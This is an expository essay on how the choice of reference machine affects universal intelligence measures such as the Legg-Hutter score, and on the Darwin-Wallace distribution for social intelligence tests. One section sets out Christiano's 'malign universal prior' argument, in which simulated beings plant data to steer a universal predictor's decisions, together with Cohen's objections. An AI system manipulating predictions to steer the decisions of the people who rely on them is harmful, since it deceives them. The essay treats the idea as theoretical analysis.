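An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such machines. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter call the dependence on the machine mostly a philosophical nuisance that arises only in specially designed examples. They suggest that a machine is natural if an agreed reference machine has a short interpreter for it. A machine that made some long, patternless string look simple would not count as natural, because its interpreter would have to contain the string.

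Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). On an ordinary machine, the record of a million coin tosses has a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. Müller then defines a new machine that prints this record when its input is 0 and runs an ordinary program when its input starts with 1. On the new machine, the record's probability is over a half. Ordinary programs need only one extra bit to run on the new machine, but an ordinary machine needs a program of about a million bits to imitate the new one.

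The machines that change the ranking of agents are less conspicuous. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters between these machines and an ordinary machine, U, in both directions. In the table below, K(U) is the number of bits U needs to simulate itself.

| Strange machine | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | Bits for an ordinary machine to imitate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
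| Müller's machine for a random record | 1 | About 1,000,000 |
| Dogmatic prior for agent π with threshold ε | log2(1/ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Equal scores for a lifetime of m steps | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |

For a threshold of ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs, little more than one typed character. For a threshold of one millionth, it needs 20. Kolmogorov expected even reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, so a limit on interpreter length strict enough to exclude a 10-bit interpreter would probably also exclude most pairs of reasonable machines.

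Imitating the dogmatic machine on an ordinary one takes a longer program, because the program must describe the ordinary machine, the favoured agent and the threshold. The program is very long if the agent is complicated, such as one that follows a long table of bad moves. But an agent that does nothing has a very short description, and so does a threshold of 0.001. A limit on interpreter length in this direction therefore excludes elaborate biases but may admit simple ones, which can do just as much harm.

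Requiring short interpreters in both directions doesn't remove the choice either. As Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out, it moves the choice to the machine that serves as the standard. Rathmanner and Hutter noted this circularity in 2011 and thought it more useful to fix some intuitively natural machine than to search for the best one. Leike and Hutter's results weaken the assumption behind that advice, that a short interpreter leaves everything important approximately unchanged, because this holds for complexities but not for scores.

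### The search for a natural machine

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) calls finding natural universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction and probably the hardest. One hope was to find a class of machines with several desirable properties or, more ambitiously, a single best machine.

Müller made the most systematic attempt. His idea was that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, as in the example of the million coin tosses. After a universal machine reads one random bit of input, it processes further input as some other machine would, so in effect it has become that machine. Repeating this produces a random walk among universal machines. If the walk settled into fixed long-run frequencies, called a stationary distribution, these could measure how natural each machine is. Averaging over all machines, weighted by these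 frequencies, would then give every string a probability that did not depend on any one machine.

Müller proved that no such distribution exists. The proof uses an endless series of universal machines. The first reads one bit, the second reads two, the third reads three, and so on. If all the bits that a machine reads are zeros, the walk returns to an ordinary machine. Otherwise it moves on to the next machine in the series. The chance of returning is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never returning is

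1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ... ≈ 0.29

Even a walk that keeps coming back eventually leaves for good, and the share of its time it spends at any particular machine approaches zero. Müller compares the series of machines to a computer virus because each one mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines have a stationary distribution. In one example, a particular string of bits resets every machine in the set to the same starting point, which stops the walk from drifting away. But there are many such sets, because relabeling the outputs of every machine in such a set by a fixed computable rule produces another, and there is no reason to prefer the original labels. Müller compares this to describing a gas, where one can list the particles' positions before their velocities or after.

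Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail for this reason. The argument is convincing against any method meant to find one correct machine from mathematics alone. It does not rule out agreeing on a machine by convention, or settle whether the machines people would actually propose often rank agents differently.

One could also average over all universal machines without requiring a stationary distribution. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, shows that this gives another universal prior of the same kind, and that every such prior can arise as an average. The average still depends on how much weight each machine gets, so one has to choose weights instead of a machine. Young's predictor can revise those weights as it sees more data, but a definition of intelligence has no data from which to revise them.

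*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes instead that everyone agree on a minimal machine that stands out as an obvious choice (a Schelling point). People could still use their favourite languages, but they would have to count the interpreters explicitly among their assumptions. There are already candidates. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* mentions Tromp's work with combinators, a very small set of symbols from which one can build any program. Hibbard preferred an ordinary programming language, with a minimum program length so that a few very short programs could not dominate the score. Agreeing on a machine would make scores comparable, but it would not show that the machine weights environments sensibly.

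A stricter approach is to accept only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies this rule to the predictions of a theory that starts from algorithmic probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its reference machine is arbitrary and proves its main theorem for any choice. According to the theorem, a universal prior contains worlds in which an agent and its environment share a great deal of structure.

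Under this rule, we cannot rank any two deterministic agents that would respond differently to some history both could reach, because their order depends on the reference machine. One can build an environment that reproduces this history and then rewards only the first agent's response. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, the first agent scores higher. Rewarding only the second agent's response reverses the order. This argument assumes that rewards after that point still count toward the score.

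### A score relative to a stated machine

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of machine. Their results refute the claim that the Legg-Hutter score is objective in the sense of needing no judgement about which environments matter, since whoever chooses the machine makes that judgement. Genewein and colleagues still describe the universal prior as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary. At most, this is true of the general rule that shorter programs get more weight, because the mathematics does not determine which machine to use.

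Once someone names a reference machine, the score is still well defined, and everyone who uses that machine is discussing the same quantity. Legg and Hutter also expected that switching between simple machines would barely affect comparisons of highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter do not refute this, because they built their machines to cause problems and did not compare machines that people might choose for other reasons. A tester could partly test the expectation by drawing environments from several ordinary programming languages and checking whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

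More exploration can also make an agent less dependent on its prior. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that explores more than is optimal under its prior. On any reference machine, its average performance approaches the best still possible given what has already happened. But this requires taking actions that the agent considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent stuck in an inescapable trap also meets this standard, because it can do no better.

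The choice of machine also affects the dispute over social environments. On a machine where other agents have short descriptions, environments that contain them would get much more weight, and some machine might even reproduce a Darwin-Wallace distribution. So the objection that the universal distribution neglects other agents can apply only to machines that were not designed with other agents in mind.

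## Why is the universal distribution said to be too general?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object that weighting environments by simplicity gives most of the weight to trivial tasks, that the environments look nothing like the places where people, animals and robots live, and that almost none of them contain another capable agent. The last objection is their main reason for proposing an evolutionary distribution. It also has the best reply, which is that simple physical laws can produce complicated inhabitants without a separate description of each one.

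### Too much weight on trivial tasks

If environments are weighted by 2^-K, where K is their complexity in bits, a one-bit environment makes up half of any sample. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. All the others, "where more interesting things might happen", would share the remaining 5%.

The exact figure depends on the reference machine, and on most machines a four-bit program does nothing. On a more ordinary machine, each program might have a header that gives the length of the body that follows. The header for a body of n bits takes about 2 log2(n) bits. There are 2^n possible bodies, so the programs with n-bit bodies have a total weight of about 2^n × 2^-(n + 2 log2 n) = 1/n². If every program produces a different environment, programs with bodies of up to four bits have about 87% of the weight, and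 those with bodies of up to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, have more than 99%.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that in many tasks this simple, a very simple program can beat the smartest human. If an environment always rewards pressing left, a program that always presses left earns every reward, while a person loses a few by trying the other buttons. The reflex agent won this way in the invented three-environment example. Hibbard adds that early rewards often count for more than later ones, so a lucky first move in a simple environment can count for more than skilful play in a very difficult one.

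Some of the simplest environments cannot distinguish between agents. For example, an environment that always sends the same observation and reward has a very short program, but every agent earns the same reward in it. Including such environments in a definition of intelligence does no harm, because they add the same amount to every agent's score, but sampling them in a test wastes time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would admit an environment only if, at every point, different actions can still lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes inescapable heavens and hells. It also excludes draughts, unless a loss in 45 moves scores better than a loss in 25, because a player can reach a position where every move loses.

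Hibbard argues that programs serve here as questions, not answers, which suggests giving longer programs more weight. He proposes a minimum program size, to stop tiny environments from dominating the score, and a maximum, which makes the set finite and so allows the weights to increase with size. He also sees a case for giving shorter programs more weight, since they occur more often in random coin tosses and one might want to weight environments by how often they occur.

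Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that any minimum complexity for test environments is arbitrary. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that a test without simple environments cannot evaluate weak agents, and that large environments usually take longer to give a reliable result.

A more serious problem is that a long description does not make a task hard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give three examples:

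- An environment has no pattern for 1,000 steps and then repeats those steps forever. Its program is long, but an agent with a large memory can master it.
- An environment is constant except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it applies a complicated formula. The exceptions soon become so rare that they hardly matter.
- An environment is complicated only after one particular sequence of actions. If the sequence consists of 20 choices between two actions, a random agent has about one chance in a million of finding it.

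A minimum of 1,000 bits would therefore still admit trivial environments padded with 1,000 bits of irrelevant detail.

A short program can also produce a hard environment, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think that an environment with a short program will always look easy. Their own discussion of games casts doubt on this view, since they observe that the rules of Go are much easier to learn than those of chess, but that learning a game's rules is different from playing it well. The environment with a 20-bit password also has a short program and is hard. Program length is thus an unreliable guide to difficulty in both directions, though the complaint about triviality still holds for programs of a few characters.

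### Worlds unlike the ones agents meet

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that even very complex environments from the universal distribution would differ greatly from anything a human, an animal or a robot faces. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe summarise a list of features that researchers consider important for human-level intelligence. The environment should contain diverse interacting objects, other agents that affect performance, and regularities on several time scales. A typical program of a dozen characters is unlikely to produce all of these.

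In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) describes two ways a universe can be unsuitable for learning. Most possible universes are irregular, so their future can't be predicted from their past. Others are regular but too simple, such as one whose whole history is a row of commas. Weighting universes by simplicity reduces the first problem but makes the second worse.

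The universal distribution gives almost no weight to the AGI preschool, a simplified world that Ben Goertzel proposed for testing and developing artificial general intelligence, because its shortest description is very long. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention the preschool as a realistic environment, but they don't want to choose such environments by hand, because the definition of intelligence would then depend on human life and would be useless far beyond human intelligence. They want a formal distribution that reproduces one general feature of natural environments, the presence of other agents.

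### Other agents almost never appear

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that there is an "almost zero" chance of randomly generating an environment that contains intelligent beings from the start of a test. They accept that some extremely complex environments could contain them, but a test can't rely on random generation to measure social intelligence. They conclude that testers have to insert other agents deliberately. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wrote that using the universal distribution might be like defining or evaluating intelligent agents for Mars, which has the same physics as Earth but no one to interact with.

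Writing another agent directly into an environment's program sharply reduces the environment's weight. If a game takes 200 bits to describe and an opponent takes another 1,000, adding the opponent reduces the weight from 2^-200 to 2^-1,200, multiplying it by a factor of 2^-1,000, or about 10^-301. A second, unrelated opponent of the same size brings the factor to about 10^-602. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, so most agents we would call capable would probably need more.

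Simple agents need much shorter programs than agents that learn or plan. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a grid world with two moving objects, Good and Evil, where the tested agent gets more reward by staying near Good and away from Evil. In the simplest version, one object always moves left and the other always moves right. An opponent that copies the agent's last move also has a short program. So the universal distribution gives weight to environments that contain other agents, but mostly to ones whose agents neither learn nor plan.

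Some capable opponents may also be simpler than they look, because K ignores running time. A chess program that examines every possible continuation needs only the rules and a short search routine. It would play perfectly, although no real computer could finish the search.

Alexander argues in *Extended subdomains* that the problem affects any benchmark made of simple test cases or generated by a simple procedure. The computer-controlled characters in an Atari game follow simple scripts. An intelligent character would be far more complex than the game, and a randomly generated script would almost never be intelligent. In his other example, an image classifier must learn to predict the labels that a second, intelligent classifier would give. The second classifier makes the test case too complex for any library of simple ones. Alexander's solution is to let the test simulate the agent it is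 testing.

Alexander's argument assumes that intelligent programs are sparse, meaning that for every length n, the fraction of programs of that length that are artificial general intelligences is close to zero. He allows for an exception, since anyone who already had such a program could invent a programming language in which a single character runs it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise accept that some reference machine would favour social environments, but they think finding it would amount to defining their distribution.

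The rarity of intelligent programs matters more than the penalty of 10^-301 for one particular agent. Nobody knows what fraction of programs are capable agents, but if one in a million 1,000-bit programs were, there would be about 10^295 such agents, and together they would have a millionth of the weight at that length.

Sparseness also doesn't rule out a simple procedure that reliably produces capable agents. Alexander himself notes that programs have learned games from backgammon to StarCraft II by playing against themselves. A trained neural network can take millions of numbers to write out, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about the combined length of the training program, any data it used and the random seed. A short program that runs for a long time can therefore produce an agent that looks far too complicated to arise by chance.

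### Can simple laws supply the agents?

The same may be true of whole worlds. People exist even though the laws of physics contain no description of them. If a short program can simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves, it doesn't have to describe each inhabitant, so the world isn't penalized for the length those descriptions would add.

Schmidhuber takes this idea to its extreme with a very short program that can run all computable universes. It spends half its steps on the first program in a list, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. Life would appear in some of these universes even if whoever wrote the program could not recognise it. This program is shorter than almost any program that computes a single universe.

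But a social environment must also connect the tested agent to the inhabitants, which takes more bits. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, illustrates this with the string formed by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on without gaps. A very short program prints this string, which contains every finite pattern, including a full record of our universe if that record is finite. But specifying where the record starts takes about as many bits as the record itself. Similarly, a program that runs all universes needs extra bits to specify which one is ours. Hutter therefore judges a theory by the length of its laws plus the length of the program that locates the observer.

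His estimates allow a rough count for a world like ours. The coordinates in the table come from a separate calculation, based on the size and age of the observable universe.

| Part of the program | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Laws of physics, written naively in about 20,000 characters | 160,000 |
| Laws of physics, in the shortest program (Hutter's guess) | Perhaps 16,000 |
| Location by index: one star among 3 × 10^22 (75 bits), one of eight planets (3) and one of 7 billion people (33) | 111 |
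| Location by coordinates, to the nearest metre and second | About 330 |
| Interface with the tested agent | Unknown |

Locating a person takes few bits compared with specifying the laws of physics. The figure of 111 bits is a slight underestimate, because a program that looks up a person by number must first recognise stars, planets and people in the raw data of the simulation. Using coordinates avoids that, but they identify a person only if history unfolds in one particular way. Hutter leaves random events out of this count. If the simulation includes them, the same coordinates will usually point to empty space. If it computes every possible outcome instead, the program needs more bits to specify which history to use.

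The interface is the hardest part to estimate. Hutter's observer only watches, so it needs one extra program to extract its observations, such as the output of a video camera, from the simulated universe. An agent taking a test also acts and receives rewards, so the environment's program must also feed the agent's actions into the simulated world and turn something in that world into a reward.

A crude interface can be short. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A program could read one cell at a fixed frequency. The agent's action could switch a second cell on or off, and its reward could depend on a third. In a world like ours, specifying three such points would take about 1,000 bits, at 330 bits each, or fewer if two of them are given relative to the first.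 However, an agent that can only change one point in space has little chance of communicating with anyone.

A body with senses and limbs would take more bits. In the discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that reading data from a hard drive in a Game of Life universe would mean adding "a ton of stuff" to the program.

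If we allow 4,000 bits for location and interface, a world like ours takes about 20,000 bits to specify and has a weight of about 10^-6,021. An agent of 1,000 bits takes far fewer bits to write in directly, and its weight is much higher, at about 10^-301. The comparison is reversed for people. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits before compression, and it leaves out everything a person learns. Simulating the laws that produced humans takes far fewer bits than describing even one human this way, and the simulation produces billions of different people with no extra bits.

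The program may simulate 14 billion years before it sends its first observation, because K ignores running time. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of running time, but even that might be a small addition. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations, and the logarithm of that number is only about 400 bits. However, an ordinary computer might need far more steps to simulate quantum physics.

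An environment with complicated agents therefore has a much shorter description if the agents arise from simple laws than if they are specified directly. Social environments still get little weight, unless some inhabited world has a far shorter description than ours.

### Christiano's simulated reasoners

Christiano thinks such worlds exist. The Game of Life shows how short a set of laws can be. Each cell's next state depends only on whether it is alive and how many of its eight neighbours are alive, so a table of 18 yes-or-no entries specifies the whole rule. The game can carry out any computation, but nobody has shown that intelligent life would evolve in it from a simple starting pattern.

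Christiano imagines someone using the universal prior to predict what a camera will record. The straightforward explanation of the recording includes the laws of physics, the camera's location and the way it encodes images. But the prior also includes programs that simulate other worlds, with very simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. Some of these beings might realise that their world could be one of these programs, guess which parts of it the program would read out, and make data appear there that match the camera's. If the match lasted long enough, the predictor would come to rely on that program. The beings could then change the data to influence any decisions based on the predictions.

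Christiano counts the bits that each step adds. If a civilisation has only a 1% chance of trying this, that adds about 7 bits. He expects its signals to be easier to read out than an ordinary camera's, because the civilisation would put them in the simplest places, which the camera's builders did not try to do. He has guessed that, among programs that do anything interesting, these might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which would correspond to only 20 or 30 bits. As another illustration, he imagines a Turing machine with 22 states that runs all of our physics. With two symbols and one tape, such a machine's instruction table takes about 280 bits. Hutter's guess for our laws is more than 50 times that.

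Cohen objects that the inhabitants cannot learn how the program reads their world, because the output rules don't affect anything they can observe. In his example, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence can reduce. Christiano replies that a civilisation can ignore the many rules that nobody could control, and aim at many of the others at once.

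*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program cannot, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* reports taking the argument more seriously than before, but still with many reservations.

The weight of social environments depends on whether very short programs can produce intelligent beings, as Christiano assumes, and not on whether the manipulation would succeed. Cohen's objection doesn't challenge this premise. If the premise is right, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe may have greatly underestimated how often such beings appear.

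This would still only partly answer their complaint. Christiano's beings gain influence over a predictor as it discards programs that don't match the data, but the weights in a definition of intelligence never change. His beings also only need to send data out of their world, whereas a social test must pass the tested agent's actions in too, which makes the interface more complex.

### What "almost zero" means

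If the shortest program for an environment with capable inhabitants has m bits, the combined absolute weight of all such environments is at least 2^-m. This lower bound is about 10^-6,021 for a world like ours, at 20,000 bits, and about 10^-385 for the imagined 22-state machine with a crude 1,000-bit interface. If the whole program needed only 30 bits, the bound would be about one billionth.

These are lower limits under three different assumptions. Nobody has a useful upper limit, because nobody knows which short programs produce intelligent beings, so "almost zero" is a reasonable but unproven guess for ordinary reference machines. Even if social environments had a combined weight of one billionth, they would affect the ranking only of agents that were almost exactly tied in all other environments.

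Environments with agents get no less weight than other environments of similar complexity. An environment of 20,000 bits has the same weight whether it contains a civilisation or a maze with thousands of randomly placed walls. Even together, all such environments have little weight. On the machine with headers and bodies, programs with bodies of at least 20,000 bits share about 0.003% of the total. Much of the apparent neglect of other agents is therefore due to the low weight of all environments that need long descriptions.

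Hibbard's minimum size would correct the low weight given to complex environments in general, but it would not make agents common. With a minimum of 20,000 bits, most sampled environments would probably still be mazes, noise and trivial tasks padded to reach that length, because programs that produce capable agents are likely to be rare at every length.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also point out that the probability of a social environment is very different once we consider evolution. An environment drawn at random almost certainly has no intelligent inhabitants. But an intelligent animal has almost certainly evolved over millions of years among others, competing and sometimes cooperating with them, so its environment is almost certain to be social. These claims are consistent because the second takes as given that an intelligent animal exists. An evolutionary distribution would build that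 fact into its weights, which the universal distribution does not do.

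## How is the Darwin-Wallace distribution built?

The difficulty of a social test depends on how capable the opponents are, so a tester has to know their intelligence before using them to measure anyone else's. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the Darwin-Wallace distribution as a way to replace this circularity with a recursion. The process starts with agents weighted by simplicity, most of which can do very little. It lets them interact, gives more weight to those that earn more reward, and uses the reweighted agents to populate the next round.

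Hernández-Orallo and colleagues formally defined the Darwin-Wallace distribution in 2011 and named it after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. They borrowed the general setup from artificial life, a field that studies simulated evolution. Such simulations usually start with a ready-made population rather than with the emergence of life.

### The starting population

The definition begins with a base environment, which is like the rules of a game without the players. It receives an action from every agent and returns an observation and a reward to each. Rewards run from −1 to 1, not from 0 to 1 as in the Legg-Hutter framework. All agents have the same possible actions, such as left, right, up and down, and the same possible observations, so in effect they have the same body.

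The base environment must also treat all agents alike, so that renumbering them doesn't change what happens. Chess breaks this rule if agent 1 always plays white, but satisfies it if a coin toss decides who plays white.

Base environments get the same kind of weight as in the universal distribution:

pE(μ) = 2^-K(μ)

Agents get their weights in the same way, possibly on a different reference machine:

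pA(π) = 2^-K(π)

At this stage, an agent's weight depends only on the length of its program and not on how well it performs. A measure that also counts running time, such as Levin's Kt, could replace K.

A base environment μ together with m agents forms a multi-agent environment, written σ. Its starting weight is the product of the separate weights:

pS(σ) = pE(μ) × pA(π1) × ... × pA(πm)

For example, a 10-bit base environment with two agents of 6 and 8 bits has a weight of 2^-24, or about one in 17 million. With two 1,000-bit agents instead, the weight is 2^-2010, or about 10^-605. So the starting distribution still has the fault that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found in the universal distribution, which is that environments containing capable agents are extremely rare. If m is 1 and the only agent is the one being tested, the starting distribution is close to Legg and Hutter's.

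Multiplying the weights assumes that the agents are independent of each other and of the environment. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that this is false in nature, where organisms and their surroundings shape each other. They accept the assumption because it lets them analyse agents and environments separately, which may also make the distribution easier to approximate.

The formula also doesn't specify whether the agents compete or cooperate, which depends on the base environment. Agents have a reason to compete if a reward disappears when one of them collects it, but several agents can benefit from a reward that stays in place.

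### Selection by average reward

Once the agents start interacting, each one has a fitness, which is the average reward it has received so far. An agent with average reward R dies at each step with probability d(R). The 2011 definition allows various formulas for d and suggests this one:

d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

The expression (1 − R)/2 converts the average reward R into a number from 0, for the highest possible reward, to 1, for the lowest. The parameter δ determines how strongly reward affects survival, and ε is a risk of death that every agent faces, however well it does. The probability of death therefore ranges from ε, when R is 1, to δ + ε, when R is −1. The definition requires δ to be between 0 and 1, and ε to be at least 0 but less than 1 − δ, so death is never certain.

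Fitness is an average, so one lucky reward matters little to an agent with a long record, and success in earlier environments still counts after conditions change. But averaging penalises agents that explore before they collect rewards, because they are more likely to die before later rewards raise their average.

An agent's risk of death depends on its own reward, not on its rank in the population. An environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 therefore causes few deaths, and one that gives every agent −1 causes many. Neither produces selection, because selection requires some agents to receive higher rewards than others.

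When an agent dies, a new one immediately replaces it, so the population always has m members. The new agent is drawn from a probability distribution over agents, not made by modifying an existing agent. The choice of that distribution matters more than δ or ε.

### Replacing the environment

After each step, a new base environment may also replace the current one, with probability c, while the agents stay. The new environment comes from pE, the same simplicity weighting as before. The agents get a new environment every 1,000 steps on average if c is 0.001, and always keep their first one if c is 0.

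Evolutionary models usually change the environment gradually, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want abrupt changes, which are meant to favour adaptable agents over specialised ones. An agent whose program happens to contain the solution to one maze may do very well until that maze is replaced, while an agent that can learn its way around any maze keeps its advantage.

This works only if agents live long enough to experience several environments. With c at 0.001, an agent that dies with probability 0.0001 per step lives for 10,000 steps on average and sees about ten changes. An agent that dies with probability 0.1 per step lives for about ten steps and usually dies before the environment changes. The 2011 definition does not link c to the death rate, so some permitted settings hardly select for adaptability.

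Selection acts only on the agents, so an environment does not become more likely because it is interesting or because capable agents did well in it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect most base environments to remain very simple and rely on the other agents for difficulty.

Some simple environments don't get harder as the other agents become more intelligent. If pressing left always earns a reward of 1, the task is no harder among geniuses than among reflex agents. An environment is social only if one agent's behaviour can affect another's reward. The 2011 paper mentions such a condition as a possible addition to the definition, but the whole approach seems to depend on it. Without it, much of the weight could stay on games in which each agent is effectively alone.

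### The distribution of degree i

Let q_i(π) be the probability that agent π occupies a given place in the population after i steps of selection. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i is then

p_i(σ) = pE(μ) × q_i(π1) × ... × q_i(πm)

The full notation also lists d and c, because q depends on both. At degree 0 no selection has taken place, so q_0 equals pA and the formula gives the starting distribution. At higher degrees, pE stays the same and only the agents' weights change.

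Suppose selection raises the share of one 1,000-bit agent from 2^-1000 to one in ten. The 10-bit environment with two such agents then has a weight of 2^-10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about one in 100,000, compared with 10^-605 at the start. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare raising the degree to the passage of time on Earth, where meeting a mammal is much more likely today than in the Precambrian.

The definition is not entirely clear about q. In it, each multi-agent environment σ gives rise to a probability for each agent after step i, but the symbol for q doesn't include σ. The simplest interpretation is that q is an average over all possible starting populations and sequences of events.

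On that interpretation, the final formula loses some of the coordination a population might have developed. Suppose agents must pass each other on a narrow path. In half of possible histories the survivors always keep left, and in the other half they keep right, so nobody collides within any one history. But q gives each habit a probability of one half, and the formula draws the agents independently, so two agents collide half the time. A draw from the Darwin-Wallace distribution therefore resembles a group of strangers from different societies more than a society that evolved together. That may suit a test of adaptability, but it gives less weight to shared conventions than real evolution would.

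To define intelligence with this distribution, one could put the tested agent in one of the m places, fill the other places according to q_i, and average the agent's reward. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that their distribution can replace the universal one in earlier definitions, and that a higher i or m makes the definition more social. There are infinitely many such definitions, since i, m, c, d and the reference machines can all vary. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) later conceded, in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, that the recursion does not easily yield a definition of social intelligence or a way to create test environments.

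### What the definition leaves out

Despite its name, the Darwin-Wallace distribution omits most of the mechanisms of biological evolution. Agents have no parents and inherit nothing. There is no mutation, which would make small random changes to a program, and no crossover, which would combine parts of two programs. Agents also have no genes separate from their behaviour, and do not differ in strength, speed or senses.

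Hernández-Orallo and colleagues exclude every evolutionary mechanism they don't strictly need, because they want to isolate the ability to adapt to other agents. Cockroaches outnumber people for reasons that have little to do with individual intelligence, but if all agents have the same body, a behaviour can become common only because it earns more reward. The researchers call the result a distribution of "mind forms", as opposed to life forms.

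The Darwin-Wallace process has no mutation, so programs never improve through many small changes that build on each other, as a complex brain can in nature. An agent can learn during its life, but its learning rule is already complete when it enters. A capable 1,000-bit agent must therefore be drawn complete, and under pA the probability of drawing that particular agent is 2^-1000.

In principle, the process does not need mutation, because pA already gives every computable agent a positive probability. Selection only has to make some agents more common. Whether it can make them common enough depends on where the replacements come from.

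### One step of selection

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give no numerical example, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose there are only two types of agent. A simple type makes up 90% of the starting distribution and earns an average reward of 0. An adaptive type makes up 10% and earns 0.6. Let δ be 0.5 and ε be 0.01, and assume that each type's average reward never changes.

The death probabilities are

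Simple: 0.5 × (1 − 0)/2 + 0.01 = 0.26

Adaptive: 0.5 × (1 − 0.6)/2 + 0.01 = 0.11

After one step, simple survivors fill 0.9 × 0.74 = 66.6% of the places, and adaptive survivors fill 0.1 × 0.89 = 8.9%. The remaining 24.5% are empty. If 10% of the newcomers are adaptive, the adaptive ones add 2.45 percentage points, and the adaptive share rises from 10% to 11.35%.

These death rates are convenient for arithmetic but too high for agents that need time to learn. A simple agent lives for about four steps on average and an adaptive one for about nine. Dividing δ and ε by 1,000 would extend these lifetimes to about 3,800 and 9,100 steps, and the population would change about 1,000 times more slowly. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues avoid the problem by letting agents interact for several steps in each generation before selection.

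### Where do the replacements come from?

In the first step, the original distribution and the current population are the same, so it doesn't matter which one supplies the new agents. In later steps, the choice affects the result. The 2011 definition allows either source, since it replaces dead agents "using pA (or q(d,c,i))". In the 2012 restatement, new agents come from the previous generation's distribution, which changes as selection proceeds.

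| Steps of selection | Adaptive share, replacements from the original distribution | Adaptive share, replacements from the current population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 10 | 18.0% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 20.1% | 67.6% |
| 50 | 20.8% | 99.6% |
| Long run | 20.8% | 100% |

If replacements come from the original distribution, nine in ten are simple, however badly simple agents do. Adaptive agents survive longer but don't reproduce. The population settles when each type loses as many members as it gains, and each type's share is then proportional to its starting share divided by its death rate. That ratio is 0.9/0.26 = 3.46 for the simple type and 0.1/0.11 = 0.91 for the adaptive type, so the adaptive share is 0.91/4.37, or 20.8%.

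In other words, selection multiplies the odds of the adaptive type by 0.26/0.11, or about 2.4, and then stops. Other rewards would give a different factor, but there is a limit. The largest possible ratio of death rates compares an agent that always earns −1 with one that always earns 1, so a type's odds can grow at most by

(δ + ε)/ε

With the values above, the limit is 51, so a type that starts with a share of 2^-1000, about 10^-301, can never exceed about 5 × 10^-300. For its share to reach even one in a million, ε would have to be below 10^-295.

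This limit on a type's share holds even if rewards aren't fixed. At most 51% of the population dies in any step, so newcomers of a given type add at most 0.51 times its starting share. At least 1% of the type's existing members die in each step. Its share therefore can't exceed 51 times its starting share. The same limit applies to the combined share of all capable agents. If that share starts at one in a billion, it can reach at most about one in 20 million.

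The definition also permits ε = 0. An agent that earns the maximum reward at every step then never dies, so the limit no longer applies to it. But it is unreasonable to require this of an agent that has to learn. An agent with an average reward of 0.99 would improve its odds against one that averages 0 by a factor of only 100.

If replacements come from the current population, more of the newcomers are adaptive as adaptive agents become more common, so their success compounds. A type with the same rewards that starts at 2^-1000 of the population grows by about 15% per step while it is rare, and reaches half the population after about 5,000 steps. With an average reward of only 0.01, against 0 for everyone else, it would still reach half, but only after about 280,000 steps.

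The Darwin-Wallace distribution can therefore work as intended only if some replacements come from the evolving population. If all replacements come from pA, raising the degree eventually makes little difference, and capable agents stay about as rare as in the universal distribution.

Replacements can also come from a mixture of the two sources. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mention reintroducing agents from universal distributions with some probability. If one replacement in ten comes from the original distribution and the rest come from the current population, then with the same rewards as before, an adaptive type that starts out extremely rare levels off at about 92% of the population. Such a type can spread as long as fewer than about 58% of replacements come from the original distribution.

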